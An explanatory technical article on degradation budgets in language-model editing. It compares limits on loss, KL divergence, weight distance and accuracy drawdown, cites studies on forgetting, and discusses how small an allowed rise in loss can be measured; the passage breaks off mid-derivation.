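# Degradation budgets in model editing: how far an edited model may drift from its original loss

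## What is a degradation budget, and why does model editing need one?

People who maintain a language model often want to change one thing about it, such as a wrong answer about a capital city. Retraining from scratch is slow and expensive, so model editing changes the trained model directly. A degradation budget is a limit, fixed in advance, on how much an edit may worsen the model's general performance. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known form, the degradation ball, which is the set of models whose average loss on general text exceeds that of the unedited model by no more than a chosen fraction. Anyone comparing editing methods then counts only the edited models inside that set.

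### Loss, perplexity and KL divergence

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and 0.05 gives 3.0. The mean loss over a large body of text is the usual measure of how well a model predicts, and lower is better.

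Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so the two measure the same thing on different scales. A loss of 3.0 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Adding 0.01 nats to the loss raises the perplexity by about 1%, whatever the starting point.

KL divergence measures how much one model's predictions differ from another's, whereas loss measures how well a model predicts a text. KL divergence is zero only when the two models' distributions agree exactly. Suppose only two tokens can come next, and the base model (the model before any edit) gives each a probability of 0.5, while the edited model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence of the edited model from the base model is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), about 0.02 nats. If the text continues with the token that gained probability, the edited model's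 loss is 0.51 nats, down from the base model's 0.69. An edit can therefore change a model's predictions while improving its loss, so it matters whether a budget limits KL divergence or loss.

### What a model edit is

Suppose the base model, with parameters θ0, completes "The capital of Mauritius is" with the wrong city. An edit replaces θ0 with new parameters θ, and it succeeds if the model then assigns a high enough probability to Port Louis. The model should also give the new answer when the question is reworded, or when the capital comes up halfway through a paragraph about the island. The rest of the model's behavior should stay the same, including its answer for the capital of Madagascar and its arithmetic.

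Names for these requirements vary. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the terms efficacy, generalisation and specificity, and adds fluency, which a model fails if it answers "baseball baseball baseball". *SCAN* (2026) uses reliability, generality and locality, and separately lists general ability, measured on tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Listing general ability separately is sensible because specificity tests usually stay close to the edit. For example, after changing Michael Jordan's sport, Meng and colleagues would ask about Kobe Bryant's. Such questions test only a small part of the preserved behaviour, meaning everything the edit was not supposed to change.

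Three editing methods recur throughout the literature on budgets.

Full fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the edit examples and allows every parameter to change. It has ample capacity to learn the edit, but the method does not confine the change to the relevant part of the model.

LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank correction to chosen weight matrices. The correction is the product BA of two thin matrices, so it has few trainable values. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 65,000 trainable values instead of 16.8 million.

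MEMIT, the method of Meng and colleagues, writes many facts at once into a model's middle layers. For each fact, it uses gradient descent to find an internal vector that makes the model produce the new answer when placed at the last token of the subject's name. It then uses a least-squares formula to update the weights of several layers so that together they produce these vectors, while changing the layers' outputs for other inputs as little as possible.

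### Why edit success alone misleads

Each of these methods has settings that trade edit success against damage. In fine-tuning and LoRA they include the learning rate and the length of training. In MEMIT the trade is visible in the formula for the change to one layer:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[k k^\top]$$

Here K₁ holds the layer's input vectors for the new facts, and R is the difference between the desired and current outputs for those vectors. C₀ summarises the inputs k that the layer receives in general text. Raising λ protects the old associations more but fits the new facts less closely. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value, but the mathematics doesn't determine this choice. A researcher who reports only edit success can therefore raise the score by lowering λ or increasing the learning rate, and an apparent difference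 between two methods may come from their settings.

The damage can be large. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) made 3,000 edits from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Plain fine-tuning reached 99.7% edit success under teacher forcing, which supplies the correct beginning of the answer and checks each next token. But the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 73.5 to 18.0. Its MMLU score fell only from 69.5 to 67.4, so a researcher who checked only that exam would have seen little wrong. When the model had to write its own answers, edit success dropped to 12.3% with a question-and-answer prompt and 1.6% without one. Some of the failed outputs from this family of experiments repeat the right answer endlessly.

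Anand (2026) found a similar gap in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, a single-author preprint. After 1,000 sequential edits, three of five pairings of model and method had fallen to chance on MMLU, while edit success stayed at 1.00 and the standard locality test showed nothing unusual. For one LoRA run, Anand chose the settings using only edit success and locality. The model's MMLU score was unchanged to four decimal places, but its perplexity rose from 9.80 to 28.96, a 47% increase in loss from about 2.28 to 3.37 nats.

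Even a single edit can badly damage a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) used ROME, a predecessor of MEMIT that writes one fact at a time, to make single edits to separate copies of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Some of these edits raised perplexity to extremely high levels, and one high-perplexity model the study tested could no longer produce coherent text.

Many papers now measure the damage after editing, which helps. *FisherEdit* (2026), for example, reports that perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000, and describes the increase as mild. But when edit success and perplexity are reported separately, readers have to decide how much extra perplexity a gain in success is worth. A budget settles this beforehand by setting a limit on degradation. Researchers can then use any settings for each method that keep the edited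 model within the limit, and compare the methods on edit success.

A degradation budget rules out edits that succeed at the expense of the model's general performance, but it doesn't guarantee that the success is real. On CounterFact, as *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) explains, an edit succeeds if the new answer is merely more probable than the old one, so 2% against 1% would be enough. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits on negated versions of the same statements, where a model that had absorbed the fact should rarely give the edit target. It concluded that shortcuts explain most of the apparent gains. An edit could presumably rely on such a shortcut and leave the model's loss on general text almost unchanged.

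### The degradation ball

Hewitt and colleagues define the ball as

$$B_\varepsilon = \left\{\, p_\theta \;\middle|\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_G[-\log p_\theta(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_G[-\log p_{\theta_0}(x)]} \le 1 + \varepsilon \,\right\}$$

Here p_θ is a model with parameters θ, treated as a probability distribution over texts, and p_θ0 is the base model. G is the reference corpus of general text, and x is a text from it. 𝔼_G is the average over G, so the numerator is the candidate's mean loss and the denominator is the base model's mean loss on the same texts. ε is the permitted relative rise in mean loss. The set contains every model that meets the condition.

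If a base model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token and ε = 0.0001, the highest permitted loss is 3.0 × 1.0001 = 3.0003 nats per token, and perplexity may rise from about 20.086 to 20.092. Over a million tokens of reference text, the total loss may grow by 300 nats. An edited model would use up this allowance if a hundred of those tokens became about twenty times less probable and the rest kept the same probabilities.

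Hewitt and colleagues chose a ratio over a fixed number of nats because a given difference means more when the loss is already low. In their example, a difference of 0.01 matters more to a model with a loss of 2.3 than to one with a loss of 3.4. With ε = 0.0001, the first model's loss may rise by up to 0.00023 nats and the second's by up to 0.00034. The ratio is also the same in nats or bits, because converting between them multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same constant.

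"Ball" is a loose term here, because the set is defined by how well a model predicts the reference corpus, not by its distance from θ0 in parameter space. A model with entirely different weights belongs to the set if it predicts the corpus well enough.

### The task that goes with it

The ball is one part of a larger task that Hewitt and colleagues call model editing with canonical examples. A canonical example is a single simple instance of a wanted or unwanted behaviour, together with a loss function that expresses the preference. In the example "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", the aim is to make the ending more probable. In another, "The nurse said" is followed by "she" or "he", and the aim is to balance the two probabilities. The editing method gets one such example per behaviour, as plain text.

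The evaluation texts are harder than the training statements. In the test split for capitals, the 119 training statements average about 10 tokens, while the 583 evaluation texts average about 110. GPT-4 wrote the evaluation texts as paragraphs that discuss a country and eventually lead up to its capital. A method that only makes the model better at completing "The capital of … is" gains little on them.

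Success is defined by a threshold on the loss, which depends on the behaviour. For capitals, the model must give the right name a probability of at least 20%, which is a loss of at most about 1.6 nats. Requiring a much higher probability would be unreasonable, since "The capital of Mauritius is" can also properly continue with "the" or "near". For the names of chief executives, the required probability is 5%, and for the pronoun task, two probabilities must be within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

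The goal is to take a base model and a set of canonical examples and return a model in B_ε with the highest possible success rate on the harder texts. Hewitt and colleagues compared the methods at ε values of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and the ranking of the methods changed with ε.

They also report losses on hard negatives, which are texts close to the edit where it should not apply. For the capitals, these are passages that lead to some other city, such as one about Japan's preserved temples that ends in Kyoto. Hard negatives are included to catch a model that now names the capital whenever the country comes up, since general text might contain too few such passages to reveal this error. They are not used to decide whether a model is in the ball.

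A degradation budget is different from the penalty that Hewitt and colleagues add when they fine-tune. Their training objective includes a term for the KL divergence from the base model, computed on general text separate from G. That term discourages drift during training but does not cap it. Membership in B_ε is a pass-or-fail test of the finished model, and it applies equally to methods, such as MEMIT, that do not train this way.

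### Nested and one-sided

Any model in the ball for ε = 0.00001 is also in the balls for 0.0001 and 0.001, so widening the budget can never lower the best success rate attainable in principle. Measured success can still fall, because the search for good settings is imperfect. When Hewitt and colleagues edited GPT-J with LoRA on the task about chief executives, success rose by 16.6 points within the 0.0001 ball and by 16.0 points within the 0.001 ball, a difference that is probably noise.

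The limit is also one-sided. It restricts only increases in loss, so a model whose loss falls is inside every ball, however small ε is. The base model is inside as well, with a ratio of exactly 1, so an editor that does nothing always stays within budget. Evaluating a method therefore requires a success score as well as a check that the edited model is inside the ball.

Ikram and colleagues state their constraint more generally, as a distance between the two losses that must not exceed a tolerance. In the simplest version, the distance is the absolute difference |a − b|, so an edited model that improved by more than the tolerance would break the rule. This hardly matters in their derivation, which at that stage assumes that the base model is at a local minimum of the loss, where small changes cannot improve it. Real models seldom are. A little extra training on text like the reference corpus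 might well lower a loss of 3.0 to 2.99. With ε = 0.0001, the ceiling would still be 3.0003, so editing could then raise the loss by 0.0103 nats, 34 times the original allowance.

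## What should the budget limit: weights, predictions or loss?

The degradation ball limits mean loss, but a budget could instead limit how far the weights move or how much the predictions change. Since 2020, researchers have tried limiting five quantities: accuracy lost on other inputs, distance between weights, KL divergence, relative mean loss and Bregman divergence. More than once, they limited a quantity that took little compute to measure instead of the one they cared about.

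### Accuracy lost on other inputs

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, worked mainly with image classifiers. They took a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They then made 1,000 separate edits, each of which gave one test picture a random and usually wrong label, and computed the *drawdown*:

$$\text{drawdown} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,\mathrm{err}(\theta_i) - \mathrm{err}(\theta_0)\,\right|$$

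Here err is the share of test pictures that the network gets wrong, θ_i is the parameters after the i-th edit, and N is the number of edits. The unedited network had an error rate of 6.3%. A single edit by plain gradient descent changed that rate by 3.8 percentage points on average. The average change was 19.4 points with the optimiser Adam and 1.77 points with RMSProp restricted to one group of layers. All three methods succeeded on at least 98.8% of the edits, so their success rates barely distinguish them.

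For each optimiser, Sinitsin and colleagues chose the settings that did the least damage among those whose edits succeeded at least 95% of the time. With a degradation budget, we instead fix the allowed damage and compare success rates.

Drawdown is easy to understand, but it is coarse and needs inputs with known correct answers. If the probability of the right class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the top answer stays the same and the drawdown is zero. It is also zero if an edit breaks fifty answers and repairs fifty others. Sinitsin and colleagues also had a stricter notion of locality, the share of inputs in a control set on which the prediction changes at all, which counts both the broken and the repaired answers.

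Their main proposal was to train a network in advance so that later edits do little harm, using a penalty on the KL divergence between its predictions before and after a trial edit. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the network had an error rate of 6.31% before editing and a drawdown of 0.86 points. With a weight of 0.1, drawdown fell to 0.65 points, but the error rate before editing was 7.19%. Assuming that the changes in error were mostly increases, the network with the lower drawdown was worse after editing, at roughly 7.8% error against 7.2%. Any budget measured relative to the base model can favor the worse network in this way if the editing method also changes how the base model is trained.

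### Distance between weights

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, wanted to limit loss. Their ideal editor minimises the loss on the new facts subject to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'}\big(L(x';\theta) - L(x';\theta_0)\big) \le \delta$$

where the sum runs over n training examples that express the facts to be kept, and L is the loss on one example. This is already close to the degradation ball, with a difference in place of the ratio and known facts in place of general text.

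They judged it too expensive to enforce. One of their two benchmarks, T-REx, has 34,039 facts and about 1.28 million training questions, and a full check would run the model on nearly all of them. So they used a substitute:

$$\|\theta - \theta_0\| \le \delta$$

Here δ is a distance between weights, not a number of nats. Zhu and colleagues got their most stable results with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single weight. With δ = 0.001, each weight may move by up to 0.001, and after every training step the method pulls back any weight that has moved further. This check takes almost no compute and needs no text.

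The justification for limiting weight change is that loss varies continuously with the weights, so a small enough change can do only a little damage. But how small it must be depends on the model and on the direction of the change. Zhu and colleagues found that a very small limit, δ, leaves the new facts unlearned, while a large one lets accuracy on the other facts drop almost to zero. They tuned δ to maximise the average of the accuracies on the new facts and the other facts, so it doesn't guarantee any particular limit on damage.

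De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, objected that a norm on the weights doesn't account for how the network turns weights into outputs, so a minimal change may alter the output for many inputs. A large change to the weights can also leave every output the same. For example, if two successive layers are separated by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, doubling the first layer's weights and biases and halving the second layer's weights has no effect on the outputs.

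It helps somewhat to penalise the squared movement of each weight in proportion to its estimated importance for earlier tasks, as Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) does. When Sinitsin and colleagues added EWC to RMSProp, drawdown fell from 1.77 to 1.24 points, but success also fell, from 100% to 98.1%. Hewitt and colleagues tried both EWC and a KL penalty in early experiments on language models and kept the KL penalty because it worked better, but they give no figures for the comparison.

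### KL divergence from the base model

De Cao and colleagues limited the change in predictions directly. Their editor is a hyper-network, a second neural network that takes in a correction and outputs a change to the first network's weights. They train it to make the correction succeed subject to

$$\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{O}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x')\big) \le m$$

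where 𝒪 is a set of other inputs and m is the permitted total. Their reason was practical. People may already have analysed and tested a deployed model's predictions, so an editor should leave those predictions alone, including the wrong ones. It should also leave the probabilities alone, because other software may depend on them, and recalibrating it after every edit would be a nuisance.

Evaluating this constraint exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it means running the model on every other input at each training step. De Cao and colleagues used random samples of those inputs instead. For models that generate whole sequences, where the possible outputs are unlimited, they summed over a set of likely ones. They also replaced the hard constraint with a Lagrangian relaxation, which adds the constraint to the training objective as a term weighted by a multiplier. The margin m was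 hard to choose, so they started with a loose one and multiplied it by 0.8 whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90% of corrections, down to a small final value.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, kept the KL divergence and dropped the limit. Their method, MEND, trains small networks that convert the fine-tuning gradient for one correction into a more targeted weight change. The training objective is

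$$c_{\text{edit}}\,L_e + L_{\text{loc}}$$

in which L_e is the loss on a rewording of the correction and L_loc is the KL divergence on a randomly chosen unrelated input. The constant c_edit sets how much drift the editor will accept for a given gain, but it puts no ceiling on the total.

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CurvDelta* that the weight of such a penalty doesn't correspond to a specific limit on drift, so one learns how far the model has drifted only after training. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned several chat models on synthetic news articles, with and without a KL penalty of the same fixed weight. The penalty nearly preserved the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5's score on hard mathematics problems, which fell from 37.2 to 36.2 with the penalty and to 23.9 without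 it. It did little for the 7-billion-parameter version, whose score fell from 49.9 to 27.6 with the penalty and to 24.5 without it.

KL divergence also depends on its direction, meaning which model's predictions it averages over. The formulas of De Cao, Mitchell and their colleagues average over the base model's predictions, so the value becomes very large when the edited model gives almost no probability to a token that was likely under the base model. Hewitt and colleagues average over the edited model's predictions in their training penalty. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the edited model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence is 1.61 nats when averaged over the base model's predictions and 0.64 nats when averaged over the edited model's. The two values are close when the change is small, so the direction matters less for a tight budget than for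 a loose one.

### The Bregman form

A Bregman divergence is what remains of a rise in loss after subtracting the part that the slope at the starting point predicts. Ikram and colleagues define it for one example as

$$d(z, z_0) = \ell(z,y) - \ell(z_0,y) - \big\langle \nabla \ell(z_0,y),\; z - z_0 \big\rangle$$

where z₀ and z are the outputs of the base and edited models, y is the correct answer, ℓ is the loss and ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the outputs. They then average over a dataset that stands for the abilities to be kept.

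The mean loss of a real language model is rarely at a minimum, because developers usually stop training before convergence and the reference text is only a stand-in for the original training data. The loss therefore has a slope at θ0, and some small changes to the weights lower it. Ikram and colleagues subtract the slope term because their editing algorithm needs a quantity that is always flat at θ0.

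For language models this turns out to be a familiar quantity. Let z be the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The usual loss is then

$$\ell(z,y) = \ln\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$$

The term −z_y is linear in z, so subtracting the slope removes it, and the formula no longer depends on the correct token. The remainder equals KL(p_θ0 ‖ p_θ), the divergence that averages over the base model's predictions. Xiao and colleagues state this identity and use that KL divergence as their limit throughout. A Bregman budget on the usual loss is therefore a KL budget, and it can be computed without correct answers.

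Rearranging the same formula shows how KL divergence and loss differ:

$$\text{change in loss} = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_\theta) + \big\langle p_{\theta_0} - q,\; z - z_0\big\rangle$$

Here q is the true distribution of the next token. If the base model gave every token exactly the right probability, p_θ0 would equal q, the last term would be zero, and limiting the rise in loss would be the same as limiting the KL divergence. Real models make some errors, though, and when an edit corrects one, the last term is negative and the improvement can offset harm elsewhere.

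### How gains can hide losses

Suppose a reference corpus has two equally common contexts, and the base model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 in each, a loss of 0.693 nats. An edit raises the loss by 0.1 nats in the first context and lowers it by 0.1 in the second, so the right token's probability becomes about 0.452 in the first and 0.553 in the second. The mean loss is unchanged, so the edited model is in the degradation ball even with ε = 0.

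The KL divergence does detect the change. If the other tokens share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before, the divergence is about 0.0045 nats in the first context and 0.0056 in the second, with a mean of about 0.005. The two values can't cancel out because KL divergence is never negative.

The example also shows that the two kinds of budget scale differently. If each loss had moved by 0.01 nats instead of 0.1, a change ten times smaller, the mean KL divergence would have been about 0.00005 nats, a hundred times smaller. A limit of 0.0003 nats on the rise in loss therefore allows a quite different amount of drift from the same limit on KL divergence, and a value of ε chosen for one budget can't be reused for the other.

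An editor could exploit the cancellation by training the model further on general text, which can lower the loss and so leave room for later damage. The definition of the ball allows this, whereas under a KL budget the extra training would use up some of the allowance because it changes the predictions. Hewitt and colleagues do not train their edited models this way. Their KL penalty pulls the model towards the base model's predictions, so it does not reward better prediction of the text.

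The opportunity probably also varies between models. Hewitt and colleagues measure loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Their Backpack model was trained on that collection, but the Pythia models they also edit were trained on a broader one called the Pile. Extra training on OpenWebText may therefore lower a Pythia model's loss more, leaving more room in the budget for damage from the edit.

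One advantage of a loss budget is that it counts improvements as gains. A KL limit would count them as damage, even though someone who maintains a model may welcome an edit that also improves its predictions elsewhere. A loss budget suits the claim that the model is no worse on average, but the claim that its behaviour is otherwise unchanged requires a limit on KL divergence.

Checking the loss takes less storage or computation than checking KL divergence. The base model's mean loss is a single number, computed once, and each later check takes one run of the edited model over the corpus. KL divergence requires the base model's probability for every possible next token at every position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a million positions, that means storing 50 billion numbers or running the base model again at each check. But KL divergence needs only inputs, so one could measure it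 on users' questions for which nobody has written answers, while the loss requires text in which the next token is known.

| Quantity limited | Can gains offset losses? | What a check needs | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (drawdown) | Yes, within each edit | Inputs with correct answers | One run of the edited model |
| Weight distance | Does not apply | The two sets of weights | Almost none |
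| KL divergence | No | Inputs only | Runs of both models, or stored base predictions |
| Relative mean loss | Yes | Real text | One run of the edited model |
| Bregman divergence, usual loss on logits | No | Inputs only | Same as KL divergence |

### Does KL divergence predict lost abilities?

A budget is useful only if the quantity it limits is related to the abilities people want to keep. The best-known evidence on this comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which studies fine-tuning on whole tasks, not edits. It compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains on given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

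Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared performance on the new task and on older ones. For the language models, the older tasks were six benchmarks, including MMLU and a programming test. At equal success on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the older abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did. They attribute this to KL divergence, which measures how far a model's predictions on the new task move from the base model's. In their account, the larger the divergence, the more the model forgets, whichever training method is used.

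Most of their evidence for this explanation comes from a much smaller system. They pretrained a three-layer network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task perfectly with many different distributions over labels, some close to its original predictions and others far from them. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the clothing pictures.

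A quadratic curve in KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting (R² = 0.96). With the other direction of KL divergence, R² was 0.93. Distances between weights fitted far less well, with an R² of 0.34 for the sum of absolute changes and 0.58 for a version weighted by importance to the old task. Changes in the network's internal activations reached 0.52 to 0.55. Shenfeld and colleagues saw large weight changes without forgetting and some forgetting after small changes, much as De Cao and colleagues would have expected.

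They also manipulated the divergence directly. The system was small enough for them to work out which perfectly accurate labelling lies closest to the base model in KL divergence, and they used that labelling for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the curve fit, because the method was still supervised fine-tuning and only the target distribution changed.

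For the language models, the R² of the quadratic fit dropped to 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in estimating KL divergence and accuracy. They acknowledge that they can't explain why a shift on the new task disrupts old abilities and don't know whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

The study leaves two further gaps for degradation budgets. It did not test mean loss on general text, so it supports KL divergence over weight distance but can't settle the choice between KL divergence and loss. It also measured KL divergence on the *new* task, where an edit is supposed to change the predictions. Raising the probability of "Port Louis" from 1% to 20% requires a divergence of at least 0.18 nats at that position, however the edit is made. A limit on this quantity could therefore never be close to zero, and the intended change would use up much of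 it.

Later tests on language models found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning leads to less forgetting and a smaller KL divergence, but the correlation between the two across all its models, methods and datasets was 0.52. A linear fit would therefore explain about 27% of the variance in forgetting, and some models with a larger divergence had forgotten less.

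Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting in the setting closest to editing, where models learn new facts from documents. They correlated KL divergence on the training domain with forgetting for two models, two sets of documents and two older skills. After training on news articles, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. After training on biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, the lowest being −0.55. Each correlation uses only six data points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The results therefore neither support nor refute the link.

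Some work already builds on the relationship. For example, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes a "KL-forgetting law" and derives further forgetting from it, so its conclusion doesn't independently confirm the law.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) partly explains why forgetting happens. In its simplest case, old and new outputs never overlap, and the model puts a fraction β of its probability on the old ones. The model's loss on new data then includes the term −ln(1 − β), which is 0.69 nats at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 0. Training on new data alone therefore drives β to zero, even if the model represents the old behaviour perfectly. If a fraction λ of the training data is old, the loss is lowest at β = λ.

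They prove that training with the opposite direction of KL divergence avoids this collapse, but the target in that case already contains the old behaviour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction. Their model is also harsher than real editing, because a language model can distinguish a question about Mauritius from a request for a recipe and need not take probability from one to give it to the other. The calculation still shows that drift has to be measured on text containing the behaviour one wants to keep, so the edit examples can't replace a reference corpus.

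## How small should the budget be, and can so small a change be measured?

Hewitt and colleagues compared editing methods at three budgets, with ε set to 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. They made the limit relative because a rise of 0.01 nats is 0.43% of a loss of 2.3 but only 0.29% of a loss of 3.4. They chose the three values of ε without deriving them, and say only that the stricter budgets are arguably the most important, since an edit should change the model as little as possible.

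For a base model with a loss of 3.0 nats per token, the three sizes permit the following:

| ε | Rise in loss per token | Rise in perplexity (from 20.0855) | Total over a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 nats | about 0.3%, to 20.1459 | 3,000 nats |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 nats | about 0.03%, to 20.0916 | 300 nats |
| 0.00001 | 0.00003 nats | about 0.003%, to 20.0861 | 30 nats |

Even the loosest of these budgets is strict by the standards of the editing literature. The perplexity increase that *FisherEdit* describes as mild corresponds to a rise of about 1.1% in loss, or ε = 0.011.

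### What could justify a particular ε?

A budget has to be larger than the error in measuring the loss, or nobody can tell whether a model has met it. With enough text and careful arithmetic, that error can be smaller than all three budget sizes, so it sets a minimum but doesn't determine which size to choose.

Variation between training runs suggests a much larger ε. Two copies of a model trained with different random seeds end up with slightly different losses, and few people would care which one they got. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five copies of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, and their losses had a standard deviation of about 0.0082 nats. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, gave nearly as much spread. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trained a 5.5-million-parameter model from five different initialisations and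 got a loss of 2.6283 ± 0.0033, a relative spread of 0.13%. On that evidence, ε = 0.001 is about as large as the variation between seeds, and the other two budgets are far below it.

These are small models with little training, and larger ones may vary less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 additional training runs of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, so one could measure the spread for a family that Hewitt and colleagues edited. For models too expensive to train twice, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run. Either way, two runs with the same loss can produce models that have learned different facts, so this variation is a standard for average quality and not for preserved behaviour.

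Another way to judge ε is to ask how much training would buy the same change in loss. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on web text. They estimated the lowest loss attainable with C floating-point operations of training as

$$L^\star(C) = 1.030 + 60.894\,C^{-0.084}$$

Differentiating this gives the relative change in compute that corresponds to a small relative change ε in a loss L:

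$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx \frac{\varepsilon L}{0.084\,(L - 1.030)}$$

At a loss of 3.0, the three budgets correspond to about 1.8%, 0.18% and 0.018% of the training compute. If training took 100 days, that would be 44 hours, 4.4 hours and 26 minutes. A compute-optimal loss of 3.0 lies just outside the range of the training runs behind the formula, but the result changes little at 2.6, which is inside the range, where the loosest budget corresponds to 2.0%. The conversion is still rough. Ajroldi and colleagues caution that compute-optimal scaling needs further analysis before it can be extrapolated reliably to unseen scales. The fitted law from which they derived the formula also had a root-mean-square error of 0.0056 nats in predicting the losses of a held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model, nearly twice the loosest budget.

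Engineers who compress models treat some very small changes in loss as no change. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) tests a method for compressing a model's memory of earlier text. On long passages from books, compression multiplied perplexity by 1.00014, which the paper treats as equal quality. Since the perplexity was about 9.0, this is a rise of 0.00014 nats on a loss of 2.2, or ε ≈ 0.00006. The compressed system would be inside the middle ball but well outside the tightest one.

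General loss is a poor guide to how much degradation an application can tolerate, which is ideally what would determine ε. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether compressed small models could still define rare words and found no absolute perplexity level that marks when they lose the meanings. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared compressed models on financial tasks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked them correctly for classification but not for answering numerical questions, where one model had better perplexity than another but did worse throughout. Neither study shows that a small budget is unsafe, because compression can do far more damage than these budgets permit (perplexity nearly doubled in one case in *Saying, Not Knowing*). But setting a tolerance for a particular task requires measuring performance on that task.

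The risk that an edit concentrates its damage is a better reason for a tight budget than average quality, since none of this supports a value as small as 0.0001 on grounds of average quality. If the entire rise falls on a subject that accounts for one in 10,000 tokens, and the base loss is 3.0, the loss on that subject can rise by 30 nats with ε = 0.001, by 3 nats with 0.0001 and by 0.3 nats with 0.00001. A rise of 3 nats makes the correct tokens 20 times less probable, whereas 0.3 nats makes them about 26% less probable. This suggests setting the allowed rise in average loss by multiplying the share of tokens in the rarest subject one wants to protect by the largest acceptable rise in loss on that subject.

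### Scoring both models on the same tokens

Losses vary widely from token to token. A model has almost no loss on the second half of a common phrase, while its loss on an unfamiliar surname may be 10 nats. Most of this variation is the same for the base and edited models, so subtracting one model's loss from the other's on each token removes it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. With tokens in place of questions, and treating them as independent for now, the standard error of the measured rise is

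$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\theta_0})}{n}}$$

where ℓ is a model's loss on one token and n is the number of tokens. If the two models read different texts, the numerator becomes the sum of their separate variances, which is vastly larger. Suppose token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats. Even if each model read 838 million tokens, the size of the validation set that Ajroldi and colleagues used, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.00015 nats, half the middle budget.

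The test on book passages shows how much pairing helps. Perplexity had a standard deviation of about 2.24 across the 20 passages, but the two systems never differed by more than about 0.01 on any one passage. The 95% confidence interval for the mean difference ran from −0.001 to +0.004. If the two systems had been tested on different passages, the interval would have been several hundred times wider. The paired interval is still too wide to certify the middle budget, because its upper end corresponds to ε ≈ 0.0002.

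Both models must also receive the same preceding tokens at every position. This happens automatically when they are run on a fixed corpus. For a chat model, its own answers may be a better reference than web pages. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the base model to generate each answer once, then feeds the same token sequence to the altered model. Any difference at a position is then due to the alteration, not to an earlier divergence in the text.

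### How much text is enough?

A rough minimum follows from a short calculation, which is original arithmetic and not a published result. Assume that the base model's probabilities match the text exactly. An edit changes the probability of each possible next token from p to p(1 + δ), where δ is small and can differ between tokens. Because the new probabilities must also sum to one, δ averages to zero under the base model. The loss on a token rises by

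$$-\ln(1+\delta) \approx -\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$$

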